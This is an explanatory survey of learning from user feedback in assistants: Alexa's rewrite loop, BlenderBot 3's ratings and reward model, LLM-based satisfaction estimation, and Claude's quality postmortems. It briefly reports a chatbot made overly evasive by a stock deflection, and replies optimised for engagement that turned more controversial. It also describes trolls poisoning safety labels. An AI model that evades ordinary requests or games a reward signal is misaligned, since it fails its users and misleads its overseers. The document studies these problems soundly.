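When a correction works, users stop rephrasing, so the system no longer gets the evidence that the correction is needed. Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues found that this had been destabilising the system (*Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI*, 2022).

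The paper gives the example of "play theme", a common mishearing of a request for the song "Team". Users rephrase, and the system learns to replace "play theme" with "play team by lorde". Users then get the song on the first attempt and stop rephrasing. If the logs record only what users said and the outcome, "play theme" appears to be a successful request. The next version of the system, trained on those logs, therefore drops the rewrite. Users start rephrasing again, the system relearns the correction, and the cycle repeats.

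Recording each rewrite in the log as if it were a step in the session, an obvious remedy, makes a bad rewrite look like something the user chose. The researchers describe a case in which "play la da dee", which had worked, becomes "play lady". When users have to ask again, the original request looks faulty, and the system may take a long time to recover or never recover.

Their solution was to decide case by case how much to trust the rewrite, using three weights:

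- α, the probability that users do better with the rewrite than without it, applies to the step from the request to the rewrite.
- β = α^ρ applies to the step from the rewrite to whatever the user says next. Here ρ measures, from 0 to 1, how similar those two are in spelling and sound.
- γ = 1 − αβ applies to a direct step from the original request to the next one, as though the rewrite had never happened.

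Suppose the user's next request closely resembles the rewrite, so that ρ = 1. If the rewrite usually helps, with α = 0.9, then β is also 0.9 and γ is 0.19, so the chain mostly follows the path through the rewrite. If α is 0.1 instead, γ is 0.99, so the chain almost always bypasses the rewrite and the system learns from what the user said.

Amazon tested the new version for nearly six weeks in six languages. It reduced defects by 23% (German) to 31% (French) compared with the earlier system. In separate tests with repeated retraining, the earlier system got worse over time while the new one improved.

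The earlier system's decline is surprising but compatible with the 2021 paper, which reported that the system's 30% advantage still held after more than a year. That figure is an average over the rewrites in use at the time, so it can stay high even as useful rewrites drop out of the table and the system loses what it had learned.

Even with the fix, the system would be slow to react if a popular rewrite that had worked for a long time suddenly stopped working. It would need a comparable amount of bad feedback to outweigh the old successes, and many users would have a bad experience in the meantime. The researchers suggested giving recent data more weight but had not yet done so, and were relying on the more frequent outside checks until then.

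### After the move to large language models

Amazon's researchers continued this line of work. *Engineering Conversational Search Systems* (2024), a review, cites a 2023 paper by Zheng Chen and colleagues, "Graph meets LLM", which takes a new approach to pooling users' behaviour. In February 2025, Amazon announced Alexa+, a version rebuilt around large language models that sends each request to the model that suits it best. Hively (2026), in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*, reports that Alexa+ is now free for all Prime members. Early access opened in Japan on 29 October 2026, according to ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026).

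Amazon's accounts of the new system don't mention the table of rewrites, so it is unclear whether any of it is still used. The table translated what people naturally said into phrases the old Alexa could handle, which an Amazon product manager has called "Alexa speak". Much of that purpose has gone, because a language model can interpret "don't ever play that song again" without a translation. A table also suits short commands that thousands of people repeat word for word, and is much less useful for long, individual requests. In open conversation, a second message is often not a correction, and Liu and colleagues found that training on users' reactions in chatbot logs gave mixed results.

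Hand-written fixes have caused problems again, this time as examples in a language model's instructions. In *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a talk that Kazuya posted as a machine transcript, an Amazon engineer described adding an example for each new bug. Accuracy fell because the examples overloaded the model and sometimes contradicted each other, and the team had to remove many. Amazon also trained some of its models on customer traffic, so users' behaviour still influences the assistant, though less directly than through a table.

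Alexa+ still mishears some requests. *From Demo to Production* (Mehta, Joshi and Sivashunmugam, 2026) describes its video search, where speech recognition produces "Life is Rough" for the film *Life Is Ruff* and users ask for "Jurassic Park Rebirth" when they mean *Jurassic World Rebirth*. The system runs a quick search of titles and attributes alongside a broader search by meaning, and uses the second if the first finds nothing convincing. With this fallback, the quality score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.50 to 0.71 for misheard titles and from 0.58 to 0.65 for misremembered ones.

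The scores come from a language model that grades the results, not from users' behaviour. Mehta and colleagues argue that clicks can't show whether a search succeeded when the user got the title wrong, and that people rarely click on anything when using a voice assistant. They checked the grader against three experts on 281 searches, and it agreed with each expert about as well as the experts agreed with one another. Designers' judgement therefore has a larger role than it did in the rewriting system, because people decide what a relevant result is and the model applies their standard.

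The team still examines live searches that score badly, but it also bases tests on features it is about to release, because past logs contain few of the requests those features will attract. Conversational requests such as "movies for date-night?" grew from under 1% of searches on Amazon's Fire TV to nearly 6% in two years. The old rewriting system could not have anticipated them, because it learned only from requests people were already making, and users tend to stop asking for things an assistant has never managed to do.

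## BlenderBot 3: public feedback checked by paid raters

BlenderBot 3 was a chatbot that Meta put on a public website in August 2022. Its users could deliberately judge each reply, whereas Alexa's users corrected it without meaning to teach it anything. Meta then paid other people to judge thousands of the same replies. The model is long out of date, but the case is still useful because companies rarely publish judgements from both users and paid raters on the same messages.

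BlenderBot 3 was a chatbot that talked in English about almost anything, could search the internet, and kept notes on what users told it (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022). Any adult in the United States could try it. Each reply had a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down icon, and a thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or other. The bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better.

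The demo caused controversy within days. Fortune (2022) quoted Joelle Pineau, Meta's head of fundamental AI research, who found some of the offensive replies "painful" but defended public demos as necessary. Pineau added in Meta AI's launch announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), that users had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 messages as inappropriate. That is fewer than 300 messages, though one offensive reply is enough to draw news coverage.

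Meta eventually released over 353,000 conversations with more than 155,000 pieces of feedback. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), Xu, Ju and colleagues analysed about 228,000 of these conversations and used them to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. In this subset, 31% of users gave feedback, so the ratings came from a self-selected minority. They rated about 4% of the bot's messages, with likes and dislikes almost equally common. That 4% is high compared with the one heart per thousand messages at Meta AI. A banner told users that their feedback could improve the system, and *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots* (2023) notes that an interface's design probably affects how willing people are to give feedback.

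### How raters judged the same messages

Meta's raters were crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Three of them called each message good or bad, and the majority decided.

| User's verdict | Bot messages | Messages checked | Raters judged good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked | 51,338 | 2,965 | 89.7% |
| No rating | 2,637,942 | 6,207 | 82.5% |
| Disliked: other reason | 5,195 | 1,390 | 70.5% |
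| Disliked: nonsensical | 26,747 | 1,515 | 53.2% |
| Disliked: inappropriate | 2,272 | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Disliked: off topic | 21,584 | 1,495 | 38.4% |

A like adds little information, because most messages were good anyway. Raters judged 10.3% of liked messages to be bad, compared with 17.5% of unrated ones. A dislike adds much more information, since raters judged 61.6% of the messages flagged as off topic to be bad.

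Even so, when the four kinds of dislike are weighted by frequency, raters judged about 49% of disliked messages good. Dislikes are still very useful for finding failures, because about half of disliked messages were bad, compared with one in six unrated ones. But a company that trained its model to avoid every disliked message would be training it against replies that raters considered good about half the time.

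Users also disliked few of the bad messages. If the checked messages were typical, about 462,000 unrated messages and about 29,000 disliked ones were bad, so users had flagged only about 6% of the messages that raters would have called bad. The gap was similar for offensive replies. Users flagged 0.1% of the bot's messages as inappropriate, while raters put the share at 1.1%.

### When a rater and a user disagree

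Some of the disagreement comes from how the researchers counted raters' votes. In an earlier pilot, Shuster and colleagues found that raters agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes, compared with about 90% and 51% in the later study. The pilot counted a message as disliked if any of the three raters disliked it, whereas the later study used the majority vote.

This rule can change the results a lot. Suppose each rater, independently of the others, calls a liked message bad 20% of the time and a disliked message bad 50% of the time. By majority vote, the raters confirm 90% of likes and 50% of dislikes. If one bad vote is enough, the same raters confirm 51% of likes and 88% of dislikes. Real raters' votes aren't independent, and the pilot used a smaller model, so this example doesn't reproduce the published figures exactly. But it does show that both sets of figures depend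 on the voting rule as well as on how reliable users were.

Users also know what they wanted, which raters have to guess. Someone who asks about Mercury, meaning the singer, and gets an answer about the planet has good reason to flag it as off topic, but a rater who reads only the text may find the answer sensible.

In other cases, users and designers wanted different things. BlenderBot 3 changed the subject whenever its safety system detected a sensitive topic, and Meta AI acknowledged that these replies might seem off topic. A user who flagged one was right that the bot hadn't answered the question, but the designers may still have been right to prefer that to an offensive answer. The off-topic flags don't distinguish these deliberate changes of subject from ordinary mistakes.

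Raters also disagree with one another, especially about matters of taste. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), the reliability of a single outside rater's judgement of satisfaction was 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, and pooling several raters increased it to 0.69. The standard formula for pooling k raters with individual reliability r, kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), gives about 0.56 for three such raters. Those raters judged a different kind of conversation, so the figure for BlenderBot may differ. In *MEDAL* (2025), a study of chatbot evaluation, raters agreed more than 95% of the time on whether replies were unsafe or false, but only about 74% of the time on whether they were repetitive. Interviews with several of these raters traced the disagreements to personal opinion. A rater who overrules a user therefore deserves more trust on whether a reply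 is false than on whether it is dull.

More recent evidence suggests that outsiders generally find it harder to tell when users dislike an answer than when they like one. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked 26 language models to guess whether users of a Chinese assistant had reacted well or badly to its answers. The most accurate model identified 89.1% of the positive reactions but only 61.5% of the negative ones. The researchers suspect this is because many complaints were about wordiness, weak engagement or insensitivity, not factual errors.

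The researchers also trained a model on users' feedback, and it identified 72.4% of the negative reactions. No model could predict purely arbitrary dislikes this well. But the trained model recognised fewer positive reactions (82.1%) than the best untrained model, and its overall accuracy was only about two points higher. Much of its advantage with dislikes therefore came from predicting them more often. They had also used AI models to select credible examples, which probably removed many arbitrary reactions.

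### Hostile users

According to Xu and colleagues, about 30% of BlenderBot's users either tried to provoke it or sent it toxic messages. The researchers counted a conversation as adversarial if an automatic safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, which was true of 26% of conversations. They call this split "relatively arbitrary". With a cutoff of 2%, the share is 42%, and with 1%, it is 47%. In a conversation of average length, 23 messages, one flagged message was enough to exceed either of the lower cutoffs.

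The share of hostile users also depended on publicity. A small advertising trial before the launch attracted far less hostility than the launch did. After the launch, many people wanted to talk about divisive politics or about Meta and its chief executive.

Hostile users often gave sincere feedback. When users flagged a message as off topic in adversarial conversations, raters judged it good 35.6% of the time, compared with 38.8% in ordinary conversations, so these flags were at least as accurate. Likes were less trustworthy. In adversarial conversations, raters judged 80.9% of liked messages to be good, hardly more than the 76.6% for messages that users left unrated. Some users may have goaded the bot into saying something rude and then liked the message.

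Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested ways of removing dishonest feedback. They gave each imaginary user about ten sentences that paid workers had labelled as safe or unsafe. Half the users were "trolls" who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. A classifier trained on all the users' labels had an error rate of 31%, compared with 4% when every user was honest.

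To find the trolls, the researchers divided the data into parts. For each part, they trained a model on the other parts and compared its predictions with the users' labels. If the model is right 80% of the time, an honest user will disagree with it on about two sentences in ten, and a troll on about seven. A single disagreement is therefore weak evidence that a label is wrong, but a user's disagreement rate across many sentences is strong evidence of whether they are a troll.

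Removing every label that the model disputed reduced the error rate to 19%. Removing everything from users who disagreed with the model too often reduced it only to 23%, because this also discarded the trolls' correct labels. Combining the two methods reduced it to 12%, fairly close to the 8% possible with perfect knowledge of the false labels. But when trolls submitted only subtly offensive sentences and always labelled them safe, the combination raised the error rate to 28%, from 21% without any filter.

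For BlenderBot 3x, the team removed all feedback from any user who disagreed too often with a model trained on other feedback. This is riskier for likes and dislikes than for safety labels. There is usually a right answer about whether a sentence contains a threat, but not about whether a joke is funny, so an honest user with unusual tastes can look just like a troll. When Han and colleagues later trained Meta AI on heart reactions, they mostly left hostile examples in the data, partly to avoid unexpected biases.

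### A reward model from both sources

Xu and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a message was good or bad, using 94,428 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users and 22,928 judgements from raters. They tested it on messages that all three raters had judged the same way.

A model trained only on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes was 80.7% accurate, or 82.0% after the team filtered out suspicious users. Training only on raters' judgements gave 88.8%, and combining the two gave 89.2%. In a separate comparison, fewer than 2,000 judgements from raters produced a more accurate model than about 80,000 user votes (82.5% against 80.7%). Adding the votes to those judgements improved accuracy by 1.3 points, but adding them to about 19,000 judgements improved it by only 0.1 points.

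Raters also supplied the right answers for the test, so it measured how well each source of feedback predicts raters' opinions. The results therefore don't show that users' feedback is nearly useless once a company has enough raters. A reward model could lose points for correctly predicting that users would dislike a reply that raters approved of. The improvement from filtering is also ambiguous, since removing honest users whose tastes differed from the raters' would raise the score too. Xu and colleagues don't report testing how well raters' judgements predict users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

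### Training with the Cringe loss

The team trained the chatbot with the Cringe loss, which Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) introduced in *The CRINGE Loss*. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after scoring every possible next token. Ordinary training raises the probability of each token in an example. This works for good replies, but a thumbs-down marks a reply as bad without showing what the bot should have said.

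The Cringe loss takes the alternative from the model itself. For each token in a bad reply, it picks another from among the model's own highest-scoring choices and applies the penalty

log(1 + e^(s⁻ − s⁺))

where s⁻ is the score of the token in the bad reply and s⁺ is the score of the alternative. If the bad token scores two points higher, the penalty is about 2.1. If the scores are equal, it is 0.7, and if the bad token scores two points lower, it is only 0.1. Training therefore pushes the bad token below plausible alternatives and then has little further effect. The total loss is the ordinary loss on good replies plus α times the Cringe loss on bad ones, where α controls how much the bad examples matter.

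The method penalises every token in a reply labelled bad, including harmless ones, so one mistaken dislike penalises a whole good reply. Adolphs and colleagues assume that nobody labels replies dishonestly, though they warn that real users sometimes will. They also assume that the model can already suggest reasonable alternatives.

Once trained, the chatbot can generate new replies to the same prompts. The reward model labels these as good or bad, and the team adds them to the data and trains the chatbot again. Xu and colleagues first tried this on a small version of BlenderBot. They measured how many of its replies the combined reward model labelled good, and how closely the wording matched replies written by experts in the lab.

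| Labels used in training | Judged good by reward model | Overlap with experts' replies |
|---|---|---|
| None (original small model) | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| Users' thumbs, used directly | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| From a reward model trained on users' thumbs | 89.5% | 16.8 |
| From the combined reward model | 90.4% | 17.5 |
| From the combined reward model, two rounds | 94.5% | 17.8 |

Using the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings directly hardly helped, and it reduced the overlap with experts' replies. The ratings worked much better as training data for a reward model that could then label every message. Measured by the reward model's grades, a reward model trained only on users' feedback achieved most of the gain of the combined one (6.2 of 7.1 points), but measured by overlap with experts' replies, it achieved only about a quarter. The grades may overstate the gains, because the reward model was grading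 replies from chatbots trained to satisfy it or a similar model.

None of this made the small model safer. In the most hostile conversations, the share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. The designers fixed this by adding their own training examples, in which politely changing the subject was a good reply to an unsafe exchange and a bad reply to a harmless one. The share of safe replies rose to 99.6%, with no loss in the reward model's score. An earlier attempt with a single stock message and no bad examples had made the model so evasive that the reward model classified only 39.7% of its replies as good.

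Real conversations exposed a weakness in the separate safety classifier, which the designers had trained on public datasets. Retraining it on demo messages that raters had labelled raised its score for detecting unsafe messages in the demo from 51 to 98 out of 100. The starting score was low partly because the old classifier had already blocked the unsafe replies it could recognise. On one of the older datasets, a set of deliberately difficult messages, the score fell from 86 to 79, although Xu and colleagues describe performance on those datasets as unaffected.

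### The result and who judged it

The team ran three rounds of training on the full-size model. After the first, they noticed that the reward model did not detect repeated phrases or missing punctuation, so they added rules to catch these. Raters then judged replies to a sample of 213 conversations and rated 85.3% of the original model's replies as good, compared with 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% after the first, second and third rounds. Off-topic replies fell from 3.2% to 1.0%, and nonsensical ones from 4.6% to 2.5%.

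The improvement is large, but it doesn't show how much the public's feedback contributed. Paid raters supplied many of the training labels and also judged the result. The team had in effect trained the model to satisfy people like those who judged it, and it might have scored nearly as well without any public feedback. To find out, the team would have needed to train one full-size model on the raters' labels alone and another on both sources, then compare the two models in conversations with live users. The sample also left out unsafe conversations, so the 94.4% doesn't apply to hostile ones.

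Live users liked 3.47% of BlenderBot 3x's messages, compared with 2.12% for the original model, and disliked 1.40%, compared with 1.63%. These figures come from only 957 conversations. If each had about 12 bot messages and the conversations were split evenly between the versions, the new model would have received roughly 80 dislikes and the original 95, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rise in likes is more convincing, but Xu and colleagues don't describe assigning users to versions at random. Users also flagged nonsensical and repetitive replies slightly more often in the new version, whereas raters found fewer of both, and the counts are too small to establish who was right.

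### Learning from what users wrote next

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used the same public data without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They trained classifiers to predict how a user would respond to a bot's message. For each new user message, a small BlenderBot model wrote 20 candidate replies, and a classifier selected one. Different classifiers favored replies likely to get any answer at all, a long answer, or a joyful one.

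Crowdworkers preferred replies chosen to get long answers, picking them over the original model's replies 12 percentage points more often than the reverse. But 12.5% of these replies were unfriendly, compared with 9% of the original model's. Crowdworkers did not prefer replies chosen to get any answer at all, and 24.5% of those were controversial, up from 17% for the original model, possibly because provocative replies are more likely to get a response.

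Replies chosen to get a joyful answer led by 9.5 points and were controversial only 8.5% of the time. Pang and colleagues don't consider this a complete success, because a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious conversations, such as those about social injustice or a user's misfortune.

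## Finding failures in chat logs and user complaints

Chatbot users' replies often show whether the last answer was any good. A user might write "Thanks, that fixed it" or "you ignored half my question" without pressing a feedback button. Alexa's correction system could use only the fact that someone had rephrased a request. A language model can also interpret the words, so a company can use one to search old chats for dissatisfied users and find out what they objected to. Researchers call this satisfaction estimation.

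### How a language model finds complaints

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to search WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, for signs that users were satisfied or dissatisfied. The nine criteria for satisfaction included thanks, praise and following the assistant's suggestions. The nine for dissatisfaction included asking for a revision, pointing out a factual error and objecting to the style. Most of the wording came from an earlier project, in which GPT-4 derived criteria from conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

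GPT-4 lists every criterion that a message meets. Suppose someone asks for a cover letter and then writes, "Shorter, please, and I never worked at Siemens." The message asks for a revision and points out a factual error, so it counts as dissatisfaction with the letter.

Of 148,715 conversations with more than one turn, GPT-4 found dissatisfaction in 13,582 and satisfaction in 5,447. Together these make up at most 12.8% of the conversations, and the method provides no evidence about how the other users felt.

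When experts classified the complaints in a sample, about half were requests for revision, 19% concerned factual errors and 7% concerned style. Requests for revision are doubtful evidence of failure, because someone who writes "now make it more formal" may be happy with the draft and ready for the next step. The 19% includes only factual errors that users noticed.

### Why accuracy hides missed complaints

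To check GPT-4's labels, four experts labelled more than 500 messages from 50 conversations and settled their disagreements by discussion. GPT-4's satisfaction labels were 91.7% accurate. About 73% of the messages it flagged as showing satisfaction deserved the flag (precision), and it found about 73% of the messages that did show satisfaction (recall). Recall was much lower for dissatisfaction. The table converts the published percentages into approximate counts.

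| Per 1,000 messages | Satisfaction | Dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases, according to experts | 156 | 297 |
| Found by GPT-4 | 115 | 144 |
| Missed | 41 | 153 |
| Wrongly flagged | 42 | 29 |
| Correctly left unflagged | 802 | 674 |
| Accuracy | 91.7% | 81.8% |
| Precision | 73.2% | 83.3% |
| Recall | 73.6% | 48.4% |

GPT-4's accuracy looks better than its recall because most messages express neither satisfaction nor dissatisfaction, and each of these that GPT-4 leaves unflagged counts as correct. A program that never flagged anything would be 84% accurate for satisfaction but would find no satisfied users. For dissatisfaction it would be 70% accurate, only 12 points below GPT-4.

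Shi and colleagues call GPT-4 effective at recognising both feelings, although it missed over half of the complaints. These misses matter little when collecting training examples, because each one only makes the collection smaller, whereas a message wrongly labelled as a complaint teaches the model something wrong. They matter much more to a company that wants to know how often its assistant fails. If GPT-4 mostly misses polite complaints, the company will also end up fixing mainly the problems that blunt users complain about.

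The experts, too, found dissatisfaction harder to recognise than satisfaction. Their agreement was 0.54 for dissatisfaction and 0.70 for satisfaction, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Hong and colleagues' models also had more trouble recognising dissatisfaction among users of a Chinese assistant.

Even the 83% precision may not hold outside the sample. GPT-4 flagged about 17% of the sample's messages as dissatisfied, but only 4.4% of the messages in the whole collection, so the sample had an unusually high share of complaints. Within the sample, GPT-4 wrongly flagged about 4% of the messages that weren't complaints. At that rate, false alarms could account for nearly all the flags in the whole collection. GPT-4 probably made fewer mistakes on ordinary conversations, but the researchers don't report checking this.

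### From a complaint to a training example

Unlike a thumbs-down, a written complaint often shows what the assistant should have said. In WildFeedback, GPT-4 summarises the user's wishes, such as a preference for short, direct answers. The researchers then take the conversation up to the answer that drew the complaint and use that answer as the rejected one. GPT-4 writes a better answer based on the summary, with an added instruction to be safe because some users want harmful content. This produced 20,281 examples. The researchers also made separate, smaller datasets in which a small model wrote both answers.

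No user saw the new answers, so GPT-4 also judged whether they were improvements. When given the user's wishes as a checklist, it rated more than 70% of its new answers as improvements. The researchers kept the rest too. Without the checklist, it often chose answers written without regard to those wishes, which suggests that its default standard for a good answer differs from what these users wanted.

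The researchers trained three small models on the pairs, using direct preference optimisation, a method that needs no separate reward model. Let d be the increase in the log-probability of the preferred answer since training began, minus the increase for the rejected answer. The penalty is

log(1 + e^(−βd))

where β, here 0.1, controls how quickly the penalty falls as the gap widens. It starts at 0.69, when d is 0, and falls to 0.13 when d reaches 20.

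Training with user feedback raised the score of one model, Phi 3, from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model compares answers with those of a reference model. But Phi 3 reached 32.5% after training on GPT-4's answers to stock prompts, so about 8 of the 10.6 points did not require user feedback. For another model, Qwen 2, the stock prompts worked slightly better than user feedback (40.6% against 39.4%).

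The researchers also built a test from 540 tasks from users whose chats were not in the training data. On this test, a LLaMA 3 model trained on complaints beat one trained on the stock prompts 45.5% of the time and lost 38.8% of the time. When the judge had a checklist of the users' wishes, the complaint-trained model won 50.8% of the time. The researchers had grouped the tasks and kept those with the most typical preferences in each group, so the test doesn't measure how the training affects people with unusual preferences. Liu and colleagues got mixed results with similar data, which is another reason for caution.

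Complaints may be more useful for deciding where to look for faults. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, studied 378 conversations about programming. Users were less satisfied when they wanted to improve existing code or build something to a set of requirements than when they asked factual questions or worked on algorithm design. Satisfaction also fell as conversations grew longer, though length may not be the cause, since correcting mistakes often makes conversations longer. Designers can use the pattern to decide which tasks to test first, even if many individual labels are wrong.

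### Asking for a score and asking finer questions

A company could skip the search for complaints and ask a language model how satisfied the user probably was. *LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 223 conversations about Microsoft's cloud software. Professional annotators held the conversations and rated their own satisfaction from 1 to 4, and the researchers used GPT-3.5 to predict the ratings.

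| Method of prediction | Error |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's most likely score | 1.19 |
| GPT-3.5's average score, weighted by probability | 0.90 |
| The average rating every time | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5's direct answer, calibrated | 0.78 |
| All nine questions, calibrated | 0.42 |

The error is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings. If three people give ratings of 2, 3 and 4, guessing 3 every time gives an error of 0.82. A model that guesses 3, 4 and 3 is off by one point each time, so its error is 1.0. A model can therefore do worse than a constant guess even if it is never off by more than one point.

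The researchers added eight more specific questions to the one about overall satisfaction, such as whether the answers cited sources, whether the citations were suitable and whether the conversation was efficient. GPT-3.5 gave a probability for each possible answer to each question. A small neural network, trained on the annotators' ratings of simulated conversations, then converted these probabilities into a prediction of a particular person's rating, a step called calibration. Calibration hardly helped when applied to the overall question alone, but with the specific questions added, it gave roughly half the error of guessing the same rating every time.

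The method sensibly combines designers' judgement with people's ratings. Designers choose the questions, and the ratings determine how much each one matters. The question about redundancy added almost nothing, while leaving out the one about whether citations were present raised the error from 0.42 to 0.57. Designers would have had to guess these weights without the ratings, and they couldn't have told from overall ratings alone whether to work on the citations or the length.

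The size of the improvement is less certain than the table suggests. The final predictions correlated with the ratings at only 0.35, which would normally reduce the error by about 6%, not by half. Both figures could be right if the correlation measures how well the system ranks each person's own conversations. Much of the gain would then come from learning who tends to give high or low scores. Removing the per-person settings raised the error to 0.60, which supports this explanation. A company would rarely have enough ratings from one user to learn such settings.

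Predicted satisfaction is also a poor substitute for accuracy. People's ratings had a correlation of only 0.22 with an automatic estimate of the share of factually correct sentences. That estimate is imperfect, but a rise in predicted satisfaction still doesn't show that a company's answers are becoming more accurate. Hashemi and colleagues also warn that predicted satisfaction scores may become less reliable once developers use them as targets.

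### How well newer methods work

GPT-3.5 is out of date, but later work has not solved the problem. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAISE, a system that tests its criteria before using them. People supply the first three to five criteria, and GPT-4 proposes more, such as "user declines with 'No'". A smaller model writes sample messages for each criterion, and the system measures how closely real messages resemble them. It keeps a criterion only if it improves predictions on conversations with known labels. After training, PRAISE needs no large language model, so running it on a large log takes little compute.

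The researchers report F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and is high only when both are high. PRAISE's average F1 across satisfied, neutral and dissatisfied messages was 57.3, 63.2 and 63.9 out of 100 on three sets of conversations about bookings and film recommendations. GPT-4, given three examples in its instructions, scored between 43 and 45. The best earlier trained system was much closer to PRAISE, at 54.9, 62.5 and 60.0.

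PRAISE at least lets designers inspect the reasons for a prediction. When an assistant offers concert tickets in New York and the user replies that the concert must be near Seattle, the system predicts dissatisfaction partly because the user said "no". Some reasons are less informative. Kim and colleagues list "user requests additional information" as an example criterion for satisfaction, but it is also one of the reasons PRAISE predicts dissatisfaction in the Seattle case.

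In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (May 2026) tested models' predictions of user satisfaction against users' own ratings. Ninety people had rated 6,474 answers from a Chinese-language assistant while planning recipes, gifts, trips or courses of study. The models had to identify the answers rated 3 or lower out of 5 without seeing what the users wrote next. This is harder than finding complaints that users have already made.

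Models that judged only the conversation had F1 scores of 0.17 to 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1. A short travel plan may delight one person and disappoint another, so a model can't tell from the plan alone whether the user liked it. Adding a summary of the user's earlier ratings and preferences, and adjusting the results to that user's usual range of scores, raised F1 to 0.37. On a subset of 20 users, the same method scored 0.41 with the original small model and 0.42 with GPT-5.4-mini. These results suggest that information about the user helps much more than a newer model, though the strongest current models might do better.

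Wang and colleagues use their predictor to compare assistants without collecting new ratings, and they recommend it for screening before a study with real users. Limiting it to screening is sensible, because a predictor that is wrong about so many individual answers could easily be biased towards one assistant's style.

### The complaints about Claude in 2025

Users also complain publicly or report problems to the company. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's assistant, Claude, reported that its answers had become worse. They were right, although Anthropic's tests had not detected the decline. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) traces it to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

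| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | A routing error starts to affect about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 |
| 25–26 August | Two more bugs appear |
| 29 August | A routine change in how Anthropic distributes traffic worsens the routing error, and complaints rise sharply |
| 31 August | The routing error affects 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour |
| 2–4 September | Anthropic releases the first fixes |
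| 12–18 September | Anthropic completes the remaining fixes |

The routing error sent requests to servers meant for much longer conversations. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or syntax errors into code. The third bug came from a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip, and sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, so an engineer who tried a user's example might well get a good answer.

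The complaints didn't suggest a single cause, because each bug produced different symptoms, at different rates, on different hardware. The routing error also affected people unequally, because if one message went to the wrong server, the follow-ups probably went there too. One person could have repeated problems while a colleague noticed none. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message.

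Anyone watching only the average rating could easily have missed the early stage of the problem. Suppose users normally dislike 10% of answers but dislike 30% of misrouted ones. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall share of disliked answers rises only to 10.16%. Detecting that rise takes about 560,000 rated answers from before the fault and as many from after it, by the sample-size formula used for A/B tests. When misrouting peaks at 16% of requests, the share rises to 13.2%, and about 1,400 ratings from each period are enough. A detailed complaint from someone with repeated failures could be useful much earlier, if somebody investigated it.

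Anthropic's tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which chats its engineers could read, especially those users hadn't submitted as feedback, according to a passage quoted in Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Users' reports therefore gave engineers evidence they couldn't get by searching the logs. In its public status updates, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs.

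But the reports didn't reveal the causes. When complaints rose on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change, because it had no clear way to match reports with recent changes to its systems. Better tests might have caught some of the bugs before users complained. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a programmer, Mike Hearn, who criticised an apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters and promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the systems that customers use.

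### The complaints about Claude Code in 2026

Complaints exposed another set of faults the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, attributes the faults to three product changes. The company quickly ruled out the systems that run the models, where the 2025 bugs had been. It began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

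Anthropic made the earliest change on 4 March because some users had complained that Claude Code thought for so long that it seemed to have frozen. The change lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. In Anthropic's own tests, this made the model slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it at medium.

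Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April in response to users who said they would rather choose lower effort for simple tasks. If it had looked only at whether users changed the lower default, it might have concluded that they were content. But people often leave a default alone without having considered it, so their inaction was weak evidence of approval. The people who complained may not have been typical either, and Anthropic hasn't published figures showing what most users preferred.

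The second fault was a bug. On 26 March, Anthropic began removing Claude's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, to reduce the cost of resuming them. The software should have done this once per session but repeated it on every later turn, so Claude kept losing the reasoning behind its choices. Users accurately described it as forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. They fixed it on 10 April.

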